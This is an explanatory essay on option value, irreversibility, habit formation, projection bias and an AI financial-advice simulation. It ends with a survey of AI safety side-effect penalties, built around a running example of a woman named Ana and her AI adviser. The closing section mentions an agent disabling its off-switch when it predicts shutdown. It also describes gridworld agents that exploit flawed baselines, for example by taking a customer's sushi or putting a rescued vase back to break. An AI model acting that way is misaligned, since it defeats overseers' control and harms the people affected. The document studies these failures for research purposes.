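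Fisher and Hanemann accept this point but doubt that it applies to most environmental decisions. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can search a forest for medicinal plants without felling it. Like the oil company, Ana may have to act to learn much of what she wants to know. Even so, the company drills a few wells before it builds a whole field, and Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right policy depends on how much one must commit before learning anything.

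For Ana, the equivalent of a test well might be a month's trial stay. If she learned from it for certain, before having to decide, whether the move would suit her, she would move in the good case and collect 70, or remain at home and collect 0, for an average of 35. The trial is then worth up to 15 to her if waiting at home would teach her nothing, and up to 5 if she could learn the same by waiting a year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) sets out the same three responses for firms deciding whether to adopt AI. They can deploy it now, at a cost they can't recover; wait, which preserves flexibility but builds no skill; or run a pilot and learn something about their own organisation before making the larger decision.

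A month abroad won't settle the question completely, though. If it gives the right answer four times in five, the average falls from 35 to 25, and the stay is worth 5 instead of 15 compared with moving without more information. If what Ana learns during the year at home is also right only four times in five, waiting is worth 20, the same as moving now. An adviser that assumes she will know for certain by next year overestimates the value of waiting.

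Choices that people can make by degrees also complicate the theory. Ana might work abroad two, three or four days a week, and Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need changing when a choice has a range of levels. The *irreversibility effect* is the tendency of people to commit less today when they expect to learn more later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails for people who strongly dislike uneven consumption over time. One intuition is that some people keep a reserve in case of bad news. If they expect a warning in time to prepare, they need a smaller reserve and can commit more now.

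### How good must an option look?

Ana learns everything on one date. The worth of many choices drifts instead, a little each month, and the question is how good a choice should look before one commits. *Real options* theory treats practical decisions such as building a factory as options that somebody can exercise once. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* is the standard work, give this threshold for a firm:

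V* = I · b/(b − 1)

Here V is the project's value if the firm invested today, counting all its future income, and it rises and falls at random. I is the cost of investing, none of which the firm can recover. V* is the level V should reach before the firm invests. The number b is always greater than 1, and a lower b means a higher V*. b is lower when V is more volatile or grows faster, and higher when the firm discounts the future more heavily.

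Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, read the rule as a trade-off between a larger net benefit and a later one. If the firm holds out for some level T, it will gain T − I when it invests, but it may have to wait a long time for that. In the standard model, the discount for the delay is (V/T) to the power b, so the plan is worth (T − I) × (V/T)ᵇ today. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives T = b(T − I), which rearranges to the threshold above. With b = 2, a cost of 100 and a project now worth 100, the choices look like this:

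| Level the firm waits for | Gain when it invests | Discount for delay | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 250 | 150 | 0.16 | 24.0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22.2 |

The best plan is to wait until the project is worth 200, twice its cost. A firm that invested as soon as the value passed 100 would gain almost nothing.

With a discount rate of 4% a year, volatility of 20% a year and no upward or downward trend, b = 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. If volatility is 40%, it must be worth about 3.7 times its cost, and if volatility is 10%, about 1.4 times. The formula assumes that the opportunity never expires, so it would be a mistake to use "twice the cost" as a rule for careers. If the opportunity disappears at a rate of 10% a year, with volatility at 20% and the other figures unchanged, the multiple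 falls from 2 to about 1.5. Job offers usually expire much sooner than that rate implies.

### What the adviser would have to represent

To count the value of keeping a choice open, the adviser's model must include what it would take to reverse the choice, when useful information will arrive, and the chance that the option will lapse before then. Few people would mention these when they ask about pay.

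Burda counts moving expenses, the home one gives up, friends, professional contacts and the value of being well matched to a particular job in the cost of getting back. Ana can replace some of these. The cost also depends on timing. Suppose Ana's employer lets her return within six months. If she will know after four months whether the move suits her, c is close to zero and she should go. If she won't know until the twelfth month, the promise is nearly worthless. An adviser that recorded only that she can return would give the same advice in both cases.

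The adviser also has to ask what Ana expects to find out, and how. "See how you feel in a year" is good advice only if something during that year could change her mind. If her partner has an interview in March, for example, the adviser can suggest waiting until then and no longer.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from the management literature that not every staged decision is a real option. A real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the loss, and a real decision to make when the time comes. For example, a written offer that runs until June gives Ana a right to act later, whereas a manager's invitation to get in touch whenever she is ready does not.

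Nobody knows Ana's figures exactly, and living abroad may also change what she values, a difficulty that *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises for life choices in general. The adviser doesn't need exact figures, because the advice changes only at certain points: a loss from coming back (c) of 20, a lapse chance of one third, and a 75% chance that the move suits her. If Ana says that coming back would be a nuisance but no disaster, and the adviser can tell that c is therefore well below 20, it can recommend the move without knowing whether c is 5 or 12.

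### Does maximising expected value miss all this?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, draws a very different conclusion from the same economics. Li argues that some tasks done entirely on computers, such as planning cancer treatment, are hard to automate reliably, and gives irreversible consequences as one of five reasons. Citing Arrow and Fisher, Li claims that standard expected-value optimisation "will systematically underweight" the value of keeping options open because it treats the decision as a one-shot calculation, and so commits too early. Li recommends that humans lead and AI support them.

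The claim is correct for one-shot models. An adviser that compares only the first two rows of Ana's table will tell her to go abroad when she should wait. But Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made the same error, so putting a person in charge does not by itself prevent it.

The claim is false for a model that includes later decisions. The 30 that Ana gets from waiting is itself an expected value. Arrow and Fisher's correction is the difference between two expected values, one calculated with the later decision in the model and one without it. A firm arrives at Dixit and Pindyck's threshold, which Li also cites against expected-value optimisation, by maximising its expected discounted gain. Burda points out that the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Li has found a fault in a model of the decision, and a designer can correct it without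 giving up expected value.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes both kinds of calculation. A small AI model works on a task and can hand it over to a stronger, more expensive model at any step. A simple rule compares the expected cost of handing over now with that of finishing alone. Shaikh points out that this ignores the option of taking one more step, seeing how it goes and then deciding. The full rule includes this option by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of choosing well afterwards. Shaikh's test on real coding models used a fixed threshold, so it does not show how much the full rule would help in practice.

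Li's criticism may still describe many chatbots. *CaRT* (2025), which trains language models to judge when they have enough information, reports that standard models typically answer a user without seeking more information. A chatbot that never asks Ana whether she could return has no value for c to use in its calculation. But a chatbot can fail to ask without undervaluing a year's delay, and *CaRT* does not test advice like Ana's.

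Full sequential models are also hard to build. With three options a year, ten years of decisions make 59,049 possible paths, even without counting what Ana might learn along the way. A real adviser would have to shorten or simplify the model, and every later choice it leaves out brings back some of the one-shot error. Li also points out that when losses have no limit, a tiny chance of disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A sequential model doesn't solve that problem, but it doesn't arise in Ana's case because her worst outcome is −40.

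### Waiting can be irreversible too

The main objection to this approach is that Arrow and Fisher's wilderness example fits decisions about a person's life poorly. An untouched forest will usually still be there next year, so waiting keeps both options open, but people can lose options as they get older. Someone who puts off trying for a child until she feels sure may find that she no longer can. A patient who postpones an operation may become too ill to have it, and a son who waits for a quieter year to move closer to his sick mother may wait too long. In such cases, advice to keep one's options open favours delay even though delay is closing the more important option.

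Economists can reply that the model treats both sides alike. The OECD notes that irreversibility can affect forgone benefits as well as sunk costs. Burda makes an exception to his argument for people who expect a totalitarian regime to close the border, since they can't postpone leaving. In Ana's case, any permanent loss from a year's delay is subtracted from the 30. If her partner's chance of retraining abroad ends this year and is worth more than 10 to her, she should go now.

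Counting both sides can reverse the usual advice. Suppose the offer will certainly lapse if Ana waits, but she could come back from abroad at a loss of 10. Staying is then worth 0 and going is worth 35. Moving keeps her options open, although an adviser that considered only what she gives up by leaving would call it the risky choice.

This reply works, but it means that an adviser cannot treat waiting as the safe answer when it lacks information. If it knows what Ana would lose by giving up the old post but not what she would lose by waiting, its calculation will favour waiting. It can also repeat the mistake. Suppose Ana asks again every January, and each time the adviser assumes that she will know what she wants by the end of the year and tells her that waiting is worth 30. If she never learns anything, she will gain 0 each year. The adviser could have noticed this by asking what she had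 learned from the last year of waiting.

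## Modelling costs that build up over time

An adviser that tells Ana every January to wait another year repeats its mistake because it considers each year separately. Small, reversible choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Ana has stayed in her job and asks the adviser every week how to finish her work. Each time, it suggests that she skip an evening with her friends, because missing one evening hardly matters and she can see them the next week.

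Say the finished work is worth 3 to her. Skipping the evening adds 1 to a stock of neglect, which fades by 10% a week, and each week she loses half of whatever the stock then is:

neglect this week = 0.9 × neglect last week + 1 (if she skips)

cost this week = ½ × neglect this week

If she skips every week, she does as follows, compared with never skipping:

| Week | Neglect | Cost that week | Gain minus cost | Running total |
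|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +2.50 | +2.50 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 1.72 | +1.28 | +7.48 |
| 8 | 5.70 | 2.85 | +0.15 | +9.63 |
| 9 | 6.13 | 3.06 | −0.06 | +9.57 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 4.39 | −1.39 | −0.47 |
| 52 | 9.96 | 4.98 | −1.98 | −59.19 |

The stock approaches 10, where the amount that fades each week equals the amount she adds. The weekly cost approaches 5, so she ends up losing 2 a week.

An adviser that considers only the current week will never find a reason for Ana to stop skipping. In week nine, skipping leaves her at −0.06. Seeing her friends leaves her at −2.56, because she gives up the 3 and still bears the effect of past neglect. Skipping therefore looks better by 2.5, as it did in week one and will in every later week. Even an adviser that knows the size of the stock of neglect will make this mistake unless it also counts the harm that skipping this week will do in later weeks.

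That cost is 0.5 this week, 0.45 next week, 0.405 the week after and so on, which adds up to 0.5/0.1 = 5. Since the work is worth only 3, every skipped evening loses 2, including the first. Waiting to stop until the weekly balance turns negative doesn't avoid the loss. If Ana stops after week eight, she is 9.63 ahead, but the remaining cost of her neglect adds up to 25.63 as it fades. She ends at −16, which is −2 for each of the eight evenings.

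### Discounting and fading

An adviser might reasonably give less weight to later costs. If a cost next week counts for d times as much as the same cost today, then:

cost of one skipped evening = 0.5/(1 − 0.9d)

| Weight on a cost one week later (d) | Cost of one skipped evening |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.59 |
| 0.95 | 3.45 |
| 0.926 | 3.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

Ordinary discounting barely changes the answer. At 5% a year, d is about 0.999 and the evening's total cost is 4.96. Skipping becomes worthwhile only if d falls below 0.926, and someone that impatient gives a cost one year away less than 2% of its full weight. A short horizon can also make skipping look worthwhile, and the error is harder to notice. If an adviser counts eight weeks of costs, the total is 2.85 and it recommends skipping. Counting a ninth week raises the total to 3.06, and the adviser no longer recommends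 it.

How quickly the neglect fades matters more. If it fades by 20% a week, skipping an evening does 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 units of harm in total, and Ana should skip it every time. If it fades by 5% a week, the total harm is 0.5/0.05 = 10.

The example also assumes that each unit of neglect does as much harm as the last. Real friends probably forgive an occasional absence but mind a long one. If the weekly cost were one-twentieth of the square of the stock, it would still be 5 at a stock of 10. But Ana would then do best in the long run by skipping about three weeks in ten, so an adviser that told her never to skip would also be wrong.

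### When a habit feeds itself

So far, neglecting her friends does not change how much Ana wants to work. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, study habits where past behaviour does have this effect. They write c for current consumption and S for the stock that past consumption has left behind, which fades at a rate δ:

change in S = c − δS

In a harmful habit, a larger stock of past consumption makes a person worse off and makes the same amount of the good satisfy her less, but it also increases what she gains from consuming a little more. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. Their examples include work and television as well as alcohol and cocaine.

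The person in their model weighs the pleasure of consuming against its *full price*, which is the market price plus the money value of all the future harm. Adding the future harm is the same correction that raises the cost of Ana's evening from 0.5 to 5. The future part is smaller if the effects fade faster or if she cares less about the future, so two people can rationally treat the same habit differently.

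A habit of this kind can have a tipping point. Suppose Ana's overwork habit fades by 10% a week, and the number of evenings she works late each week is 0.2 times the habit, minus 0.5. At a habit of 5, she works half an evening, which replaces exactly what fades, so the habit holds steady. At 6, she works 0.7 of an evening while only 0.6 fades, so the habit grows. At 4, she works 0.3 while 0.4 fades, and the habit dies out. One busy month before a deadline can therefore push her past 5 and leave her working late long afterwards. Becker and Murphy make the same point about people who start taking drugs under the stress of war and cannot easily stop. They also argue that strong addictions end only when the person stops abruptly. Cutting Ana's habit from 8 to 6 would not last, because the habit would grow again.

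Under this model, an adviser has little reason to stop anyone from consuming. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but say they would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them. If Ana already knows how much harm her evenings do, subtracting 5 would again count that harm twice, so the adviser's job is to supply facts she lacks, such as how slowly friendships recover. People can act on such facts. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that Americans smoked 34% fewer cigarettes per head 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on the health risks.

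It is less clear how many people calculate this way. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds that the earlier evidence for the model is very fragile. It tests the model using cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet introduced, and finds that smoking fell after the announcement. That suggests that smokers look ahead, but someone can react to next year's price without foreseeing how much she will want a cigarette by then. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others. An adviser therefore cannot assume that everyone who asks has already accounted for all the later effects of a choice.

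### When people misjudge their future tastes

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Let s′ be a person's state today, s her state at some later time, and u(c, s) the satisfaction she will then get from consuming c. Her prediction is a mixture:

predicted satisfaction = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

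If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If α is 1, she expects to feel exactly as she does today.

Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who would receive it just after lunch, 42% of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. People make larger mistakes when predicting their habits. Among American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that overconfidence about self-control may explain part of this gap.

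In the weekly example, a skipped evening costs Ana 0.5 now, which she feels, and 4.5 later, which she has to predict. If α is ½, she counts only half of the later cost. Skipping then seems to cost 2.75, less than the 3 she gains, so she skips the evening even though she knows that neglect builds up.

She may also overestimate how much she will enjoy what the work earns her. Suppose her salary rises from 40 to 50, she spends all of it, and she enjoys only the amount by which her spending exceeds what she is used to. Each year she gets used to half of the remaining difference. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, enjoyment levels off as spending rises, but this example uses a straight line to simplify the arithmetic. The raise gives her 10 in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, or about 20 over ten years. With α at ½, she expects about 60. Loewenstein and colleagues show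 that people who make this error tend to spend too much early on and then, as they get used to it, spend more and save less than they had planned. They may also end up working more than they planned, though the paper cautions against pressing that conclusion without more evidence.

This changes what it means for an adviser to respect Ana's choice, because she can have all the facts and still misjudge how she will feel. The adviser could remind her in June that she had meant to stop working late by then. It could also ask her to think about how people get used to things, which made predictions more accurate in research cited by Loewenstein and colleagues. A cooling-off period of a few days helps with decisions made in a passing mood, but not with a habit that takes months to form. The adviser also cannot rely on experience to teach her. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues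 describe, people bargaining over an object learned to correct their offers over five rounds, then made the same mistake when the object changed.

The bias can also make a loss look worse than it will be. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who are not on dialysis estimate the quality of life on it at 0.39, but patients report 0.56. An adviser that told Ana she would miss her friends as badly after five years abroad as in the first month would probably be exaggerating. An adviser should allow for people getting used to losses as well as gains.

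### A lifetime of advice about money

Money is the easiest stock to follow over a lifetime. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) followed it under advice from GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model at the time of the study. They asked about 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. After checks, they kept 952 responses. Only 34% of the descriptions mentioned an amount in dollars.

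The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each year works as follows:

1. The program picks messages written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any personal figures in them with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four kinds of investment.
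4. The program draws that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns at random, and updates the person's savings.

In the paper's example, a 22-year-old earns $29,480 and has no savings. The chatbot suggests saving 15–30% of income, among other things. The smaller model converts this advice into $22,847 of spending and $6,633 of saving, and after a year of returns the person has $7,267. The chatbot has no memory of previous years, so earlier advice affects later advice only by changing the person's circumstances, mainly their savings.

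Simulated people who followed the advice typically retired with over $1 million. Nearly all had a substantial reserve by age 30, whereas more than 20% of the survey respondents in every age group had less than $10,000. Over 99% of the simulated people owned shares at some point, compared with two thirds of the respondents, and the proportion of their money in shares fell after age 45. On these points, the advice was closer to what economists recommend than people's actual behaviour was. Choukhmane and colleagues found similar results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

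The advice was much worse at telling people when to use their savings. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income and spending both fell by about half, even though they had money set aside for this. In retirement, more than 85% of the recommended withdrawals were no higher than 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb that the economists' model almost never follows. To reproduce this much saving, that model would have to assume that a person values next year's spending about 4% more than this year's. The adviser built up a stock and left too much of it unused, whereas the danger with Ana's evenings was that an adviser would ignore a stock.

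The chatbot's advice improved when the researchers wrote messages that gave the person's full income and account balances, stated assumptions about the economy and told the chatbot to act as a professional adviser. Spending fell less after a job loss, and only about 9% of withdrawals stayed at or below 4%. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing the balances.

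### How the user's wording changed the result

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran the simulation with messages from only one group at a time, keeping the random events the same.

| Group whose messages led to less wealth | Difference at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low financial literacy, compared with high | $45,878 (4.1%) | 2.35 points less in risky assets |
| No experience of AI money advice, compared with some | $99,797 (5.7%) | 4.3% less saving |
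| Women, compared with men | $59,890 (4.1%) | 3.48 points less in risky assets |

The dollar figures for literacy and gender are imprecise, with standard errors more than half their size. Still, as with the missed evenings, a few percentage points in one year's portfolio make almost no difference, but the gap compounds over a working life.

To separate the effect of wording from that of stereotype, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not mention the writer's gender. Women's messages led to 0.92 percentage points less in risky assets whichever label they carried, and the female label lowered that share by another 0.54 points. About two thirds of the difference therefore came from what people wrote and one third from how the model treated the label. Less wealth does not prove worse advice, since someone who dislikes risk may be right to hold fewer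 shares. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the model's advice reflects a fair estimate of women's needs or a bias.

The type of question also matters. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several chatbots to recommend stocks. The chatbots produced undiversified portfolios, choosing stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies got. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports de Silva's warning that AI companies may have an incentive to promote certain products.

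The simulated people ask the chatbot for advice once a year, never ask a follow-up question, and always do what it suggests. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that researchers know very little about whether real people act on such advice. The simulation also does not track friendships or health, so a 25-year-old who saved by never going out would appear as a success.

### Who chooses the stocks?

A critic can object that whoever builds the model determines the advice by choosing which stocks to include. In the weekly example, suppose an evening of work also adds 1 to a stock of skill, which fades by 5% a week and benefits Ana by 0.15 a week for each unit. The added skill is worth 0.15/0.05 = 3 over time. With the figures about her friends unchanged, skipping dinner now gains 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the adviser should recommend it.

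Becker and Murphy explain why some people swing between overeating and dieting by splitting the single stock in their model into two. Appetite, which builds up and fades quickly, makes people eat more, while weight, which changes slowly, makes them eat less. Together they produce a cycle that looks much like bingeing. The account is plausible, but adding a stock is easy, and a modeller who can keep adding them can explain almost any behaviour and justify almost any advice.

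Leaving a stock out of the model is also a choice, but the case for including one is stronger if it helps to predict something people can check, such as whether friends stop inviting Ana after a month of cancellations. Asking people to judge the advice months later could also reveal costs that the modeller forgot. Neither method can determine how much a friendship is worth compared with a skill, which is for Ana to decide. The adviser can at least tell her that its advice depends on whether she learns anything from these evenings. She can judge that more easily than she could guess that the model includes a skill stock.

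### Money has a balance and friendship doesn't

Ana's bank records exactly how much she has saved and at what interest rate, so she can see when she has saved too little in a month. Her skills are harder to track, but she can test some of them, for instance by trying to hold a conversation in a language she used to speak. Her friendships are harder still to measure, because there is no agreed unit and they depend partly on other people's feelings. A friend who has slowly lost interest may give no sign of it until the calls stop, and by then the loss may be permanent.

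This favours money whenever an adviser compares the two, because the adviser can put a precise figure on the salary but has only a vague concern to weigh against it. People may already have the same bias. In *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) argue that people put too much emphasis on income and status and give too little time to family, friends and hobbies. They find support in data on commuting and reported well-being. An adviser that learns from people's choices could copy this mistake and add its own bias towards whatever it can measure precisely.

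Counting messages or dinners would give the adviser only a proxy for the strength of Ana's relationships. If it maximised that count, it would encourage her to send more messages, such as birthday greetings, without necessarily bringing her closer to anyone.

Forecasting any one person's life is hard, but the adviser may need much less than a full forecast. With a gain of 3 and a first-week cost of 0.5, the advice depends on whether the effect of neglect fades by more than one sixth a week. At exactly that rate, about half of it is gone after four weeks. So the adviser can ask Ana whether things were more than half back to normal a month after she last cancelled on her friends. If they weren't, she should go to dinner.

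## Penalising the loss of options directly

An adviser can ask Ana about her friendships only if its designer thought to include them in the model, and every designer will forget something. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed a general penalty that doesn't require designers to list everything that matters. A system loses points for the possibilities it closes off while pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is. The researchers call a change that nobody asked for a side effect, and the amount subtracted for it a *side-effect penalty*.

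Researchers developed the main methods between 2018 and 2020 and tested them on very simple game-playing programs, called agents. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to cross a room quickly and will break a vase if it takes the shortest path. Its designer could penalise breaking vases, but would then need another penalty for lamps, and so on. Forbidding all irreversible actions wouldn't work either, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A general penalty for irreversible actions can handle both cases. Walking round the vase takes little extra time, so a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile, while the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

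*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a reason to protect options in particular. Designers usually notice a faulty objective only after it has caused a mistake, and correcting it then doesn't help if the agent has already wrecked the equipment. An agent that keeps many goals achievable will probably keep the right one achievable too, even if nobody has told it which one that is. The same reasoning applies to Ana, who might find out next year that she asked for the wrong thing.

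### Three ways to measure a lost option

*Relative reachability* starts from how quickly one can get from one state to another. If the fastest route from x to y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is γ to the power N, where γ is a number slightly below 1. A state that is permanently out of reach scores 0. The penalty compares the present with a *baseline*, the course of events against which one measures an action's effects:

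penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

Here R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a weight the designer chooses. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Ana could be running her department in one year if she stayed, but only in five years if she went abroad first. Going abroad would lower the reachability of that future from 0.90 to 0.59, a loss of 0.31. If it ruled that future out permanently, the loss would be 0.90.

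Older methods penalised an agent based only on whether it could return to where it had been. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty. An adviser that used this method would apply the full penalty to Ana's resignation and add nothing for selling the flat and letting her professional licence lapse.

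*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, and the agent estimates how well it could do on each of them after a given action and after doing nothing:

penalty = λ × (sum of the absolute changes) / (sum of the values after doing nothing)

The weight λ roughly expresses how far the designer distrusts the main objective. With three made-up goals, Ana's move might look like this:

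| Goal | Best she could do if she stays | Best she could do if she moves | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run her department | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Speak another language | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Own a home | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 14 |

The penalty is λ × 14/20 = 0.7λ. Of this, 0.3λ comes from things that would get easier for her, so counting only losses would reduce the penalty to 0.4λ.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because they worry about keeping control of the agent. If an agent predicts that its designers are about to switch it off, disabling the switch would improve its prospects on almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so.

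A third method, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) present in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gives a bonus for what remains possible. The agent assumes that somebody will set it a second, unknown task in the same surroundings, starting from wherever the first one left things:

bonus = β × D × average over possible tasks of γ^(steps needed to finish the task)

D is 1 when the first task is over and 1 − γ before that. Each state the agent might have to bring about counts as a task, and all these tasks are equally likely. An agent that has broken the vase earns nothing for any future task that involves putting flowers in it.

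In this form, the bonus also rewards an agent for stopping other people from using things up. If someone is eating, the agent can keep more future tasks possible by taking the food away. The repaired version adds an imaginary copy of the agent that has followed the baseline, and gives the bonus for a task only once both have finished it. The agent then gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. In a world without chance events, the repaired bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. For the department job, Ana's bonus before weighting would be the smaller of 0.90 and 0.59, which is again 0.31 less than she would get by staying.

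### What the grid-world experiments found

Researchers tested these methods on gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the 2020 experiments, one board had a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a customer, and the agent could spoil the customer's meal by moving the dish off the belt. On another, a vase stood on the shortest path. On a third, a box blocked the way, and the agent could either push it permanently into a corner or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. On the last two, boxes stood between the agent and several coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per game, counting interference on the sushi board and damage on the others.

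| Added to the ordinary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

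The second row shows why it isn't enough to check only whether the agent can return to the starting position. Moving the box in either direction makes that position unreachable, so the agent forfeits its whole reward either way and takes the shortcut. The future-task agent pushes the box aside, because some later task might require moving it again. But the exact calculation ran out of memory on a board with three boxes and three coins, and the neural network that replaced it still left about one side effect per game.

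Turner and colleagues tested their full method on five boards, and it achieved the best possible outcome on all of them. Relative reachability, with the settings they gave it, did so on three, and an ordinary agent on two. They drew the extra goals at random, so the goals carried no information about vases or people, yet on one board five goals were enough. If different goals required very different things, a designer would have to draw an enormous number before finding one that discouraged side effects. Turner and colleagues conclude that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes along with the ability to pursue others. This is the best evidence for a general penalty, because it suggests that a designer can protect what somebody wants without knowing what it is.

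### Compared with what?

Every one of these measures needs a baseline, and researchers have found a fault with each of the obvious choices.

| Baseline | What the present is compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things stood when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | How things would stand if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own success |
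| Stepwise inaction | How things would stand if it had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores delayed harm that it has already set off |

If the baseline is the starting state, any later change counts against the agent, even if somebody else made it. In the 2018 experiments, agents with this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away from the customer, while an agent with no penalty mostly did not. Such an adviser would score better if Ana talked her best friend out of emigrating, because the friend's departure would close off futures that were open when Ana first asked for help.

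The inaction baseline avoids that fault but creates another. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt and rewarded an agent for rescuing it before it fell off the end. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back to break. An agent with no penalty almost always left it safe. Suppose Ana asks an adviser to help her stop smoking, and the adviser earns its reward on the day she stops. If it had never answered, she would still be smoking. Under a penalty that counts every change, the adviser therefore loses points for each further month she goes without cigarettes, and it would score higher if she started again.

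Stepwise inaction penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a success. To catch delayed harm, the method also projects what will happen if the agent does nothing after the action. This looked like the best choice in 2018, but Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample in their 2020 paper. An agent opens the door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the default outcome is that the vase breaks, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. In the same way, if Ana has handed in her notice and has two weeks to withdraw it, losing her post is now the default. An adviser with this baseline would not gain by reminding her of the deadline.

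Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action, but only the first is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and giving the reward for as long as the result lasts. An adviser that earned points for every month Ana stayed off cigarettes would have no incentive to cause a relapse. This works if the designer can specify the lasting result, which is easier for smoking than for "help me sort out my life".

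For an adviser, inaction means not answering, and people often act without advice. Suppose Ana has an 80% chance of moving if the adviser says nothing and a 90% chance if it recommends the job. The recommendation is then responsible for only a tenth of the options she loses by moving and a tenth of the raise. If the adviser talks her out of a move she would have made, and the offer lapses, the inaction baseline penalises it for the options abroad that she has lost. Using "Ana stays where she is" as the baseline instead builds in a preference for staying.

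### How much should a lost future cost?

Suppose Ana has ten equally weighted possible futures, and moving permanently closes three of them. If w is the weight on the whole penalty, the penalty for moving is 0.3w. If the adviser otherwise counts only her raise of 10 units, it gives the move a score of 10 − 0.3w and recommends moving when w is below about 33. The score is +4 at w = 20 and −2 at w = 40.

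Nothing in the method determines w. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which recorded what the designers really wanted. Designers can have such a score for a gridworld because they know the right answer, but nobody has one for Ana's life. In 2020 they used the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. By this rule, w would be just under 33, the highest weight at which the adviser still sends Ana abroad. But the rule makes sense only if the agent ought to complete its task, and Ana hasn't decided whether she ought to go. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful, which has the same problem. In their experiments, the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still lists the lack of a principled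 way to choose λ among the main limitations of attainable utility preservation.

Unlike quasi-option value, the charge also stays at 0.3w however much Ana stands to lose if the move goes badly.

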